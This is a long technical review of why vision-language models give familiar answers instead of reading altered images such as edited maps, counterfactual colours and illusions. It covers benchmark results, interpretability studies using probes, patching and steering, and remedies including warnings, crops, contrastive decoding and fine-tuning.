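A nearby country's flag lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini much more than a distant country's flag, which had little effect. A sensible person might respond the same way, because a flag next to a dish is often a real clue to its origin, and the clue is more believable if the dish could plausibly come from that country. Some of the errors in the last column would probably have occurred without the flag, since neighboring countries have similar food and clothing, but that doesn't explain the drop in accuracy.

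Weaker models' behavior is harder to defend. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 44.9% to 10.4% even when the flag came from a distant country. It seems to have relied on the flag almost regardless of the object shown.

When GPT-5 was wrong but had not followed the added cue, it named India and China more often than other countries. Irawan and colleagues suggest that pictures from these countries are more common in the training data. Guessing a common country is sensible if the test resembles the training data, but this test deliberately spreads its objects across many regions. A model would have the same problem with maps if it had learned that nearly all of them show the modern coast and then had to read a collection of historical ones.

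Maps often include cues of this kind, such as flags, logos and place names. If a title names one country but the map shows the coast of another, a model might follow the title and misdescribe the coast, even though its answer came from the picture.

### Errors the view explains and errors it only excuses

This view offers a good explanation for errors on unclear images. It may also explain why models in the test by Alzahrani and colleagues gave the usual number more often when a part was missing than when one was added. A leg that seems to be missing could be hidden behind another, so not seeing it is fairly weak evidence that it isn't there, whereas an extra leg is harder to explain away. Mapmakers also leave things out for ordinary reasons. They simplify coastlines at small scales, so a missing cape may just have been too small to draw. A model that adds the cape anyway has still misread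 the map, even though the cape exists on the real coast.

The view is less convincing for pictures that people can easily make out, such as the altered animals in VLMBias. If the models could not see these pictures clearly, relying on the usual number was sensible, but their poor vision still needs an explanation. If they could see them clearly, the calculation gives no reason to prefer the usual number.

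A model can give a reasonable answer without weighing the evidence. On nearly every ordinary map, a model that always describes the familiar coast will give the same answer as one that weighs the evidence carefully. The two should differ when the image becomes sharper or altered maps become more common, because only the careful model would then change its answers.

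## Telling the explanations apart with control tests and evidence from inside the models

To separate the three explanations, a test has to vary whether the model has learned the coast, how clear the map is, and how likely an alteration seems, so pictures of familiar subjects alone are not enough. Alzahrani and colleagues similarly argue that the small edits, high counts and geometric shapes in VLMBias make it hard to tell errors caused by priors from ordinary limits of vision.

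### A test with familiar and invented coasts

The test uses a map of a well-known coast and a map of an equally intricate invented one. The designers copy each map and remove a peninsula of the same size from both copies. On all four maps, a red dot marks where the peninsula is or was. The model sees one map at a time and answers the question, "On this map, is the marked point on land or in the sea?" Half of the prompts begin with a warning that someone may have altered the map.

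Designers can make a matching unfamiliar coast by cutting up the outline of the familiar one, mirroring some of the pieces and joining them in a new order. This keeps most of the bends but should make the whole hard to recognize, which the designers can check by asking the model to name the place. Some of the edits should add a peninsula, because if they all removed one, a model that always answers "land" would look like one that had memorized the coast.

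The table below uses invented numbers to show what each explanation predicts. Under override, the model always reads the map correctly, but on the edited familiar coast its memory determines the answer 60% of the time. Under the other two explanations, the model can make out what is at the dot only 40% of the time. When it can't, it answers from memory on the familiar coast and guesses on the invented one. Half of those guesses are right, so its accuracy on the invented coast is 40% + 60% × ½ = 70%. After a warning, a careful reader stops trusting its memory and guesses on both coasts when it can't make out what is at the dot.

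| Map (percentage correct) | Override | Poor sight | Reasonable inference, no warning | Reasonable inference, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar coast, unedited | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Familiar coast, edited | 40 | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Invented coast, unedited | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Invented coast, edited | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Without a warning, all three explanations predict the same scores on the familiar coast. The invented coast separates override from poor sight, but only if the designers compare the scores themselves. Many analyses of such tests compare only how much accuracy drops after the edit, and both explanations predict a drop of 60 points on the familiar coast and zero on the invented one.

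The columns for override and poor sight assume that the warning has no effect. But a warning might also weaken an override, so an improvement on the edited familiar coast would not be enough to show reasonable inference. Results on the unedited familiar coast help distinguish the two. A model that processes the image well and stops relying on memory should still get this coast right, whereas a model that was reasonably using memory to fill in an unclear image should do worse, because the warning makes it rely less on memory for a coast it can't make out.

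### A similar test with optical illusions

The closest existing test uses illusions instead of maps. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered 27 classic illusions so that the right answer to each reversed, for example by making two equal circles unequal. They also made control versions of the original and altered pictures by removing the surrounding shapes that cause the illusion. These controls serve the same purpose as the invented coast, since they require the same comparison but don't resemble a famous picture.

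The researchers asked 15 models two opposite questions about each picture, such as whether the circles were the same and whether they were different. They counted a model as correct only if it answered both questions correctly. The table gives the percentages for four of the models. The last column is the drop in accuracy on the illusions divided by the drop on the controls.

| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, changed | Control, original | Control, changed | Ratio of drops |
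|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72 | 4.45 | 96.55 | 52.24 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52 | 20.90 | 92.07 | 50.17 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 | 27.55 | 88.97 | 49.17 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41 | 14.07 | 74.48 | 10.72 | 0.13 |

Sun and colleagues interpret a ratio well above 1 as memory overriding vision, a ratio near 1 as competition between the two, and a lower ratio as weak vision. Their conclusion that different models fail for different reasons is plausible, but the ratio has the same weakness as comparing drops on the two coasts. The scores on the changed controls are more informative. GPT-5 got only about half of these right, so it had trouble seeing the differences even with no illusion to remember. Yet it got almost none right when the familiar pattern was present. Poor vision alone doesn't explain that drop, unless the surrounding shapes also made the comparison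 much harder.

GPT-5's accuracy on the controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the changes became stronger, which is puzzling because a larger difference should be easier to see. Until someone explains this drop, the controls are an uncertain measure of the model's visual perception.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, an instruction similar to the warning about altered maps. On illusions of size, GPT-5 gained 63.97 points on the changed pictures but lost 84.30 points on the originals. They take the gain as a sign that the model could see the changes all along, but a model that switched from answering "the same" to answering "different" would produce much the same result. If GPT-5 had compared the circles properly, it should have kept most of its score on the originals.

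### Reading the altered detail inside a model

With open models, researchers can study the calculations that produce the answers as well as the answers themselves. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, about 30 in many of the smaller models. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer updates.

Researchers can read a hidden state with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a particular fact from the numbers in that state. Vo and colleagues used one to check for extra legs, and it was right 95.26% of the time, compared with 49.71% for the complete model.

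Another method, called the logit lens or early decoding, applies the model's own final step to an earlier layer:

word scores at layer l = W × norm(h at layer l)

Here h is the hidden state of the last token, norm is the model's final normalization step, and W is the matrix that turns a hidden state into a score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary. The result shows which word the model would choose if it stopped at that layer.

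Golovanevsky and colleagues used this method to follow the competition between the picture and the model's memory. Their dataset, Visual CounterFact, contains the blue strawberry and 574 other objects in unusual colors, each with an ordinary version. They made the altered versions by isolating each object on a white background and changing its hue but not its shading. The dataset also has 877 pairs of pictures that reverse the usual sizes of two objects, such as a fly drawn larger than a strawberry.

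When the question was about "most" strawberries, "red" gained probability in the middle to late layers of LLaVA-Next, but "blue" overtook it in the last layers. When the question was about "this" strawberry, the model usually settled on "blue" by the middle layers, though "red" still rose slightly afterward. A remembered association, such as strawberries being red, can therefore be active inside a model without determining its answer.

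The competition between memory and the picture was less visible in the other two models. With the "most" question, the leading answer changed at some point for 58% of the colored objects in LLaVA-Next, 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro. Answers to general questions about size also often followed the picture, and Qwen2-VL's accuracy on them fell from 96.64% with ordinary pictures to 23.15% with altered ones. This is the opposite of the error with the missing peninsula, where the model answers from memory when it should use the picture.

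### Steering the answer toward the picture or memory

To find out whether they could control this competition, Golovanevsky and colleagues calculated steering vectors. They showed a model each altered picture with the "this" question and again with the "most" question, subtracted one hidden state from the other and averaged the differences:

steering vector = average of (h with "this" − h with "most")

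Adding this vector to the hidden state of the last token pushes the model toward the picture, and adding its negative pushes it toward memory. The researchers did this at several middle-to-late layers of each model. On color questions, they moved 90% to 94% of answers from memory to the picture, and 46% to 57% from the picture to memory. On size questions, they moved 67% to 86% toward the picture and 28% to 52% toward memory.

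These rates cover only questions that the model had first answered wrongly. They are also weak evidence about real cases of memory overriding a picture, because the dataset seems to contain few of them. When the models gave a wrong color for "this" object, their answer usually differed from the correct one only in shade, as between gold and orange.

Steering also changed the models' attention. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head gives each earlier token a weight and collects information from the tokens in proportion to these weights, so it can bring information from the image or the question to the point where the answer begins. Changing the question from "most" to "this" raised the share of LLaVA-Next's attention on the image by at most 13 percentage points in any layer, while the steering vector raised it by up to 40.

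Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, looked for the attention heads that favor either the picture or the model's learned knowledge. They used absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had models complete the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma 3 both answered "moon". With it, they tended to answer "sun". Across more than 430 scenes, adding the picture reduced LLaVA-NeXT's share of usual answers to 27%.

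The researchers then picked the 20 heads that most favored the usual word and the 20 that most favored the word from the picture, together about 4% of the heads in LLaVA-NeXT. The picture-favoring heads gave 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 22% for the average head. When the researchers strengthened the heads favoring the usual word and weakened the picture-favoring ones, LLaVA-NeXT gave the usual word 74% of the time. The same change raised Gemma 3's rate to 83%, from a starting point that the paper gives as 24% in one place and 18% in another. The reverse change lowered LLaVA-NeXT's rate to 16%.

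Making the same change to 100 random heads had little effect. The picture-favoring heads also seemed unnecessary for image recognition in general, because weakening their attention to the image didn't change the models' accuracy on ordinary questions about objects. When Ortu and colleagues blanked out the 10% to 30% of the image that these heads attended to most, LLaVA-NeXT gave the usual answer much more often, while blanking out random parts made little difference. The words from the picture therefore came from specific parts of it, much as the answer about a missing peninsula should come from one stretch of coast.

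### Switching between two questions

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of these heads in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. They tested five open models with 3 to 10 billion parameters on the colored objects from Visual CounterFact, asking both what color the strawberry is "here" and what color a strawberry is "usually".

Their main method is activation patching. The researchers run a model twice on the same picture, once with each question. They save the output of one component, such as an attention head, from one run (the source) and insert it into the other (the target). If the answer moves toward that of the source run, the component carries information that affects the choice. They measure this with a restoration score:

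restoration = (D patched − D target) ÷ (D source − D target)

D is the logit of the usual color minus the logit of the altered color. A score of 1 means inserting this one output had as much effect as changing the whole question, and a score of 0 means it had no effect.

Only 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads in each model stood out. Some of the earlier ones redirect information, and in two of the three model families they do this by moving attention between the image and the text. A few late heads add the answer word. The researchers then switched off the heads that promoted the choice, setting their output to zero. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed. The last two columns are from a second experiment, in which they identified the heads by changing the picture but not the question.

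| Model | Pictures in main analysis, of 467 | "Usually" answers changed | "Here" answers changed | Second experiment, "usually" | Second experiment, "here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 73 | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 212 | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 80 | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

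In the main analysis, a model without these heads could still report the color in the picture but in most cases could no longer give the usual one. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the picture by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory. The result held fairly well on absurd scenes, where switching off the heads changed 38% to 59% of the usual answers and 4% to 14% of the answers about the picture. However, the analysis included only 17 to 33 of these scenes per model, and the difference was not statistically significant for LLaVA-NeXT.

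The second experiment weakens the claim about defaults. In three of the five models, switching off the heads found by changing the picture affected answers about the picture more than answers from memory. The researchers say both experiments support their conclusion, because even the largest of these effects, 40.6%, is below the 68% to 96% in the main analysis. But the percentages come from different sets of heads, and the experiment shows that reading the picture can also depend heavily on a few heads.

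How the researchers chose their pictures matters more for maps. They kept a picture only if the model named the altered color when asked about "here" and the usual color when asked about "usually". This left 16% to 45% of the pictures. For most of the excluded pictures, the model probably gave the altered color to both questions, since accuracy on the "usually" question was low. But the rule also removed every picture whose color the model misread, along with every one where it answered the "here" question from memory instead of from the picture.

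The study therefore explains how models switch between two sources when they can use both. Its analysis would have excluded errors such as reporting land where the map shows sea, so it does not explain why models make them.

### When a model answers from memory

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied the missing case in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They tested ten open models with up to 72 billion parameters on 493 pictures with altered colors from the same dataset. For each picture, they checked whether the altered or the usual color scored higher in the model's last layer. The usual color scored higher for 22 to 212 pictures, depending on the model.

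The researchers then measured how much the hidden states for an altered picture, such as a blue banana, differed from those for the ordinary one. This difference was about the same whether the models favored "blue" or "yellow". The average for pictures where the models favored the altered color was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average for the others. If the models had failed to register the blue, the difference should have been much smaller when they favored "yellow". Linear probes also identified the altered color about equally well in both groups, from an early layer. This is good evidence that these models had registered the altered color even when they favored the usual one.

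The same study also used activation patching. The researchers copied the hidden states for the yellow banana into a run with the blue one, and 60% to 84% of answers changed from the picture's color to the usual one. This replaces nearly all of the model's information about the blue banana with information about a yellow one, so "yellow" is a correct reading of the inserted picture. The result shows that the answer depends on visual information at that layer, but it doesn't show that memory had overridden that information in the cases where models failed.

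Steering gives a more direct estimate of how many errors researchers can correct this way. On 293 new pictures, it raised accuracy by at most 3.8 points. By our calculation from the published scores, the three models tested made roughly 34 to 48 errors each, and steering corrected 6 to 16 of them. That is a far smaller share than the 90% or more that Golovanevsky and colleagues reported for colors, although the two studies steered in different ways and counted different cases. Even if the models had the right color available every time they failed, steering usually did not recover it.

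Color is also an easy case because it covers most of the object, whereas a missing bay changes only a small part of a map. The extra legs that Li and colleagues recovered in their WhatIfVis study are more comparable to a missing bay, but a leg is still a fairly large feature.

### Information that a model may not use

A detail that researchers can read from a hidden state may have no effect on the answer. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) examined wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photograph. In 68% to 91% of the errors by three open models, the right answer was the top word in at least one middle layer. Yet when Zhang patched those layers with hidden states from correctly answered questions, only 1 answer out of 50 changed in the most successful setting.

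When a model wrongly answered "no", its middle layers favored "yes" in 95% to 100% of cases. When it wrongly answered "yes", they favored "no" in fewer than 5%. The high percentages do not necessarily mean that the models had detected the object, because middle layers that favored "yes" for almost every question, whatever the photograph showed, would produce the same pattern. The failed patching is also hard to interpret, because Zhang replaced the hidden state of only one token at a time. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that patching only the last token left 90% to 98% of answers unchanged, while patching all the tokens changed at least 96%, because the visual information was spread over many image tokens.

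A small informal experiment from July 2026 avoided the first problem by looking for object names instead of "yes" and "no". It used Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a method that estimates how a small change in a layer would affect the words a model produces then or later. The experimenter asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether pictures contained a particular object, such as a lamp. The model said yes every time, including for all 39 pictures without the object.

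At the image tokens inside the model, the names of objects in the picture had a median rank of 16 out of 32,000 words, compared with 111 for an absent object that the question mentioned and 430 for absent objects that it did not. The ordinary logit lens also separated present objects from absent ones in this way. When asked which of two objects was in the picture, the model answered correctly in at least 75 of 78 cases, so it could use the information when the question required a choice.

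This experiment has had no formal review and covers one old, small model and 13 kinds of object. It also concerns a tendency to say yes, not a memory of how a particular thing looks. But it is a good reason to ask "land or sea?" in the coastline test and to vary which word comes first.

*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (Wang and Xu, 2026) is the most relevant study for questions about position. Wang and Xu inserted spatial information into the hidden states of ten models at different layers and measured its effect on the answer. The information affected the answer only when inserted in the middle layers or later, and the effect varied with the model and the form of the prompt. A probe that finds a red dot's position in an early layer would therefore be weak evidence that the model uses that position.

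### Which errors the studies cover

Each study selected its cases differently, so the results answer different questions.

| Study | Cases analyzed | Did the model have to read the picture correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Golovanevsky and colleagues, steering | Questions first answered wrongly | No |
| Ortu and colleagues | Scenes where the usual word won without the picture | No |
| Lietzow and colleagues, colors | Pictures with the expected answer to both questions | Yes |
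| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, hidden states | All 493 altered colors, divided by which color won | No |
| Zhang | Wrong answers about ordinary photographs | No |

Only Lietzow and colleagues' color analysis was designed to exclude misreadings. Ortu and colleagues had no such filter, so when one of their models completed the sentence with "moon", it may have recognized the sun in the picture and ignored it, or mistaken it for the moon. "Moon" is also not clearly an error, because the sentence did not tell the model to describe the picture.

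The study by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues is the most relevant to the missing-peninsula error, because it compares failures with successes and checks whether the detail was present in both. Its results support the override view for the colors of large, isolated objects. There seems to be no similar study of small changes in shape, where poor vision is more likely to matter.

### The same measurements on a map

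In the coastline test, researchers could also train a probe on maps of invented coasts to tell from the model's hidden states whether the dot is on land or in the sea. Because the coasts are invented, the probe can't learn from them where any real peninsula lies. Researchers would then apply it to the edited familiar coast in cases where the model wrongly answers "land". If the probe still classifies the dot as in the sea, the model has encoded the change. If the probe does no better than chance there but works well on new invented coasts, the familiar coast may be affecting how the model represents the map. If it fails on both, poor vision is the likelier cause, although the detail may be present in a form that a simple probe can't read.

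A patching experiment could then test whether the model uses what it has registered. For both the familiar and the invented coast, researchers would copy the hidden states of the image tokens around the missing peninsula into a run with the unedited map. If the answer changes to "sea" on the invented coast but stays "land" on the familiar one, the model can use the detail, but its knowledge of the real coast probably prevents it from doing so on the familiar one. These experiments require access to hidden states, so outside researchers could run them on open models such as Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, but only OpenAI could run them on GPT-6 Astra and only Anthropic could run them on Claude.

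## Whether instructions, reasoning, image tools or training remove the error

Attempts to fix the error also give evidence about its cause, and many need no access to the model's hidden states. An enlarged view should help most if the model has trouble perceiving the image. A warning that the map may be unusual should help most if the model is making a sensible guess from prior knowledge.

So far, these remedies have reduced the error without removing it. Nearly all the tests use pictures other than maps.

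### Warnings

Alzahrani and colleagues warned 16 models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw. Average accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points to 53.8%, and the prior-following rate fell by 4.8 points to about 34%. The warning made almost no difference to people, who already answered nearly every question correctly. In the earlier tests by Vo and colleagues, similar instructions had raised accuracy by less than two points.

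The warning changed few answers, which does not fit easily with the view that the models were making reasonable inferences. A careful reader who gave the usual number only because altered pictures are rare should have changed many more. The warning also had little effect on accuracy for ordinary pictures, which should have fallen if the models had stopped filling in unclear details from memory.

The few answers that did change favor the override explanation. Each question had four options, so a model that gave up the usual number and guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time. But correct answers rose nearly as much as usual ones fell, so in most of these cases the models could apparently count the parts once they stopped relying on the usual number. These are averages, though, and may hide changes in both directions.

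### Unfamiliar pictures and neutral wording

Another approach is to make the subject harder to recognize. *Beyond Perception Errors* tested this on four of the VLMBias subjects by flipping the pictures vertically, rewording the questions, or doing both. The new wording asked models to count the visible legs and report them as "ITEMs", instead of asking for the legs of "this animal". The table gives average percentages for 14 models.

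| Version | Accuracy | Prior-following rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture and question | 11.6 | 76.7 |
| Flipped picture | 13.3 | 70.9 |
| Neutral wording | 15.0 | 69.5 |
| Both changes | 20.7 | 58.9 |

The two changes together helped every model and raised average accuracy on animals from 3.6% to 22.2%. Flipping a picture doesn't enlarge the parts or remove anything around them, so poor vision is a less likely explanation here than in the tests without backgrounds. But the neutral wording also introduced the word "visible", which may have prompted the models to look more carefully. Only about half of the familiar answers that disappeared were replaced by correct ones, so many models still miscounted.

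The equivalent on a map would be to replace place names with letters and flip the coast. This could work for a question about whether a marked point is on land or at sea, but it would be risky for questions about direction, because a vertical flip swaps north and south.

### Writing out the reasoning

Reasoning before answering gives a model more steps but usually no more information about the image, because the image vectors stay the same. The model also draws on every sentence it has already written.

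Suppose a model misreads the altered map and begins its reasoning with "The dot is on the peninsula south of the bay." It may then point out that a peninsula is land and conclude that the dot is on land. Each step follows from the one before, so the reasoning looks sound, but it repeats the misreading. Wei and colleagues suspected this kind of error when a chain of thought lowered Kimi K2.5's score on choropleth maps.

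Reasoning improves results on altered pictures slightly. Alzahrani and colleagues turned on the reasoning mode of two Qwen3.5 models and two Gemma 4 models, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points on multiple-choice questions and 4.6 points when the models had to write the number. The prior-following rate fell by 3.2 and 4.1 points respectively.

A test with board games suggests why reasoning may not be enough. *Beyond Perception Errors* showed 14 models the final positions of games such as tic-tac-toe and asked who had won or lost. With the same pictures, half of the prompts gave the usual rule and half reversed it, so that a player with three in a row lost. Some prompts replaced "winner" and "loser" with the made-up labels "KAP" and "POM". The table shows accuracy in percent, and guessing would give 50%.

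| Prompt | Usual rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.1 | 52.5 |
| Reasoning first | 85.0 | 74.1 |
| Made-up labels, direct answer | 65.4 | 63.1 |
| Made-up labels, reasoning first | 84.8 | 84.1 |

The models did much better with reasoning, but they still did about 11 points worse under the reversed rule. With the made-up labels, that gap almost disappeared, but it returned when the prompt explained that one label meant a favorable outcome and the other an unfavorable one.

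Much of this difficulty came from language, since a similar gap appeared when the models received the board as text. The test therefore measures how models handle an unfamiliar rule rather than an unfamiliar picture. Still, it shows that reasoning can raise a model's overall score considerably while much of its preference for the familiar case remains.

### Crops and enlarged views

In July 2026, *Seeing What Is Actually There* tested whether showing a model the right part of the picture helps. Its benchmark, PriVE-Bench, contains 722 original images and 1,469 altered ones in five domains. PriVE-Tools adds prepared views of the altered images, including a box around the relevant area, a crop of it, and a zoom panel showing the whole picture with an enlarged detail. The views don't name or explain the change.

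The table gives accuracy in percent for the eight models, averaged over the five domains. The last two columns show how many percentage points accuracy changed when the researchers added a crop or a zoom panel to the test on altered images.

| Model | Ordinary images | Altered images | Change with crop | Change with zoom panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 | +4.5 | +4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 | +10.1 | +11.8 |
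| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3 | 31.6 | −2.5 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7 | 40.3 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8 | 27.5 | −2.4 | +0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1 | 37.5 | −5.7 | −8.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.9 | 39.7 | −7.2 | −5.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 30.5 | −1.6 | −0.7 |

The views helped the two commercial models, so poor vision probably caused some of their errors. But with a crop of the right area, GPT-5 still gave the familiar answer about 47% of the time, down from 51.3% without it. The zoom panel reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 51.0% to about 40%.

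Most of the open models did slightly worse with the extra views. InternVL3.5-38B gave fewer familiar answers with a crop, but also fewer correct ones, because unclear and other wrong answers increased by 8.5 points.

The results also depended on the kind of change. The next table gives averages over all eight models. For each domain, it shows either the crop or the zoom panel, whichever had the better effect on accuracy.

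| Domain | What the researchers changed | Accuracy on altered images | Prior-following rate | Better view | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object existence | Removed an expected part | 52.8 | 43.3 | Crop | −4.3 |
| Counting | Changed the number of parts | 17.0 | 77.9 | Zoom panel | −3.1 |
| Fashion | Changed a logo or monogram | 29.5 | 68.4 | Zoom panel | −2.5 |
| Everyday objects | Changed a usual attribute | 53.9 | 45.5 | Crop | +4.4 |
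| Brain scans | Replaced the tumor area with the same area from another type of scan | 34.6 | 59.2 | Zoom panel | +5.3 |

Even with a zoom panel, the models gave the familiar answer to about 79% of counting questions. This fits the override view, but a model that counts poorly may also do so with a larger picture. On average, the extra views did not help with missing parts, which are probably the closest match to a missing peninsula.

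The researchers deliberately made the test harder by reminding models of the usual fact before asking the question, which may have encouraged familiar answers, and by turning reasoning off where they could. But they also made it easier by choosing the relevant area themselves. In ordinary use, a model has to call the cropping tool and find the right place itself, and it may do neither if it is confident about the familiar coast.

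The researchers also showed models the ordinary and altered pictures together. Accuracy improved in seven of the eight models, by 7.8 points for GPT-5 and 11.4 for Gemma 3 27B. Average accuracy across the models rose 12.1 points on counting but fell 17.4 on object existence, possibly because the ordinary picture prompted the models to report the part that was missing from the altered one. Showing a reference map beside an unusual one might therefore help models report some changes to a coast but make others harder to report.

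Alzahrani and colleagues tried directing models to the right area by changing their internal attention. They first found that Qwen3-VL-8B gave 35.2% more attention to the changed parts of the picture when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. In 14 open models, they then doubled or tripled the attention that selected heads gave to those parts, before the weights were rescaled to add up to one. In some versions they also hid the rest of the picture from these heads.

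Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average. The method adds no new information, so the gain supports the idea that models underuse detail they already have. But the gain is small, even though the researchers marked the right area by hand and reported the best of 12 settings for each model.

### Shrinking the picture

Models sometimes read a smaller picture more accurately than a larger one. For *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) made 112 pictures of ordinary scenes, each with a word or an object hidden in the overall pattern of light and dark. People can find the hidden content by squinting or looking from farther away.

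The researchers first asked 11 models what each picture contained and whether anything was hidden in it. The models found between 0% and 5.36% of the hidden words and objects. Telling them to adjust the contrast and zoom in or out made almost no difference. Even when the question named the hidden content, the highest score was 10.71%.

Then the researchers shrank the pictures, usually to between 32 and 128 pixels, and asked the models again. Every model now recognized at least 91% of the hidden words and objects. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 0% to 100% on both. In trials on one typical picture, changing the brightness and contrast almost never worked.

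These results show that telling a model to "zoom out" does little unless the image is also changed, and that a model may miss a large pattern because of the picture's scale rather than the pattern's complexity. They support the view that models see poorly, but provide little evidence about learned expectations, because the hidden content did not contradict a familiar fact.

Shrinking a map might make an unusual overall outline easier to notice, but it could erase a small change. If a map showing an area 400 kilometers across were shrunk to 128 pixels wide, a bay 5 kilometers wide would take up less than two pixels. Showing the model both a small copy and a close view would avoid this tradeoff.

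### Subtracting the answer to a distorted picture

Some researchers have changed how a model chooses its words rather than the picture or the question. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, visual contrastive decoding, to stop models from describing objects that aren't there.

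The method runs the model on the original image and on a copy with random noise added. The noise hides visual detail, so the answer to the noisy copy should depend more on prior knowledge. In one of the researchers' examples, a model shown a black banana became less likely to call it black, and more likely to choose yellow or green, as the noise increased. The method then reduces the score of each answer that does well on the noisy copy:

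new score = (1 + α) × score on clear image − α × score on distorted image

The weight α is normally 1. Suppose that on a clear map, "land" scores 3.0 and "sea" scores 2.5, so the model wrongly answers "land". On a distorted map, "land" still scores 3.0 but "sea" falls to 1.0. The new scores are:

land: 2 × 3.0 − 3.0 = 3.0

sea: 2 × 2.5 − 1.0 = 4.0

The answer changes to "sea". If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of "sea" rises from 38% to 73%.

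This works only if the model has detected some sign of the sea. If "sea" scored 1.0 on both the clear and the distorted map, its new score would still be 1.0, and the model would still answer "land". The method also includes a plausibility rule, which normally removes any answer less than a tenth as likely as the top answer on the clear map. The rule would therefore remove "sea" if it scored more than about 2.3 points below "land" on that map.

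The formula can also make a correct answer wrong. An ordinary map with a smudge over the peninsula could produce the same four scores, and the formula would then change a correct "land" to "sea", because it discounts the prior whether or not the prior is right. If most of the maps are ordinary, this could cause more false reports of missing land.

Leng and colleagues reported clear gains on three models, including up to 7.4 points on POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. But *ClearSight* (2025) points out that processing the second image makes answers much slower, and that subtracting the language model's expectations can make the text less coherent. According to *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (2025), noise sometimes fails to bring out the error the method is supposed to subtract. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation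 of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) tried smaller or edited images instead of noisy ones.

The most serious criticism is that the gains came from pushing the model toward answering "yes". Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that distorted images mostly made LLaVA-1.5 answer "no", so subtracting the scores from those images pushed it toward "yes". This raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on a part of POPE where the model had said "no" too often. Where it already said "yes" too often, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Telling models to answer "yes" if possible produced gains similar to those from the contrastive methods.

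The plausibility rule accounted for most of the remaining improvement. In many of the original comparisons, the model picked its next word at random, weighted by probability. If "no" has a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, the model will sometimes answer "yes". The rule removes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%. Always choosing the most likely word, known as greedy decoding, has the same effect without a second image.

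In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by examining LLaVA-1.5's internals. In 96.5% of the cases where the model wrongly said an object was present, the correction pushed it further toward "yes". When three models described images, greedy decoding produced fewer invented objects than visual contrastive decoding. With LLaVA-1.5, even random numbers of a similar size worked better than the correction.

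These later tests all used ordinary photographs, so they do not rule out a benefit on altered images, where the noisy copy might bring out the familiar answer more reliably. But the push toward "yes" may cause errors on the question "Is there land at the marked point?", because the correct answer is "no" where a peninsula has been erased from the map.

### Training on unusual examples

Training could improve how the model sees, weaken its reliance on the usual answer, or both. *Beyond Perception Errors* trained two small Qwen2.5-VL models to count the legs of simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. One version of each model learned by imitating correct answers (supervised fine-tuning), and another learned from rewards for correct answers (reinforcement learning).

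The table shows their accuracy on the altered animals in VLMBias after training, in percent. Both had started at zero.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.8 | 22.2 |

The skill carried over from simple drawings to realistic pictures. The models still did well on ordinary animals, so they had not just learned to answer "five" every time.

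But the gains on other VLMBias subjects were smaller and less consistent. If the training had taught the models to rely on the image in general, they should have improved on flags and logos as well, so they seem to have learned something narrower about counting legs. Fine-tuning on WhatIfVis carried over better, at least to questions about color.

In the leg-counting experiment, accuracy on ordinary pictures changed only slightly, with some small losses. The losses were clearer with the board games, where models trained only on the usual rule improved on that rule but did worse than before on the reversed one. Training only on the reversed rule had the opposite effect. Training on both rules improved results under both, even on games left out of the training.

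For maps, this suggests training on a mix of altered and ordinary coastlines, and testing on kinds of changes that were not in the training data. A model trained only on maps with erased peninsulas might start reporting missing land where the coastline is intact.

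## Using these models where unusual inputs are likely

Prompts, tools and training don't fix all of these errors, so people who use a vision-language model on maps of changing coasts need to know how many changes it will miss, and a single accuracy score is a poor guide to that.

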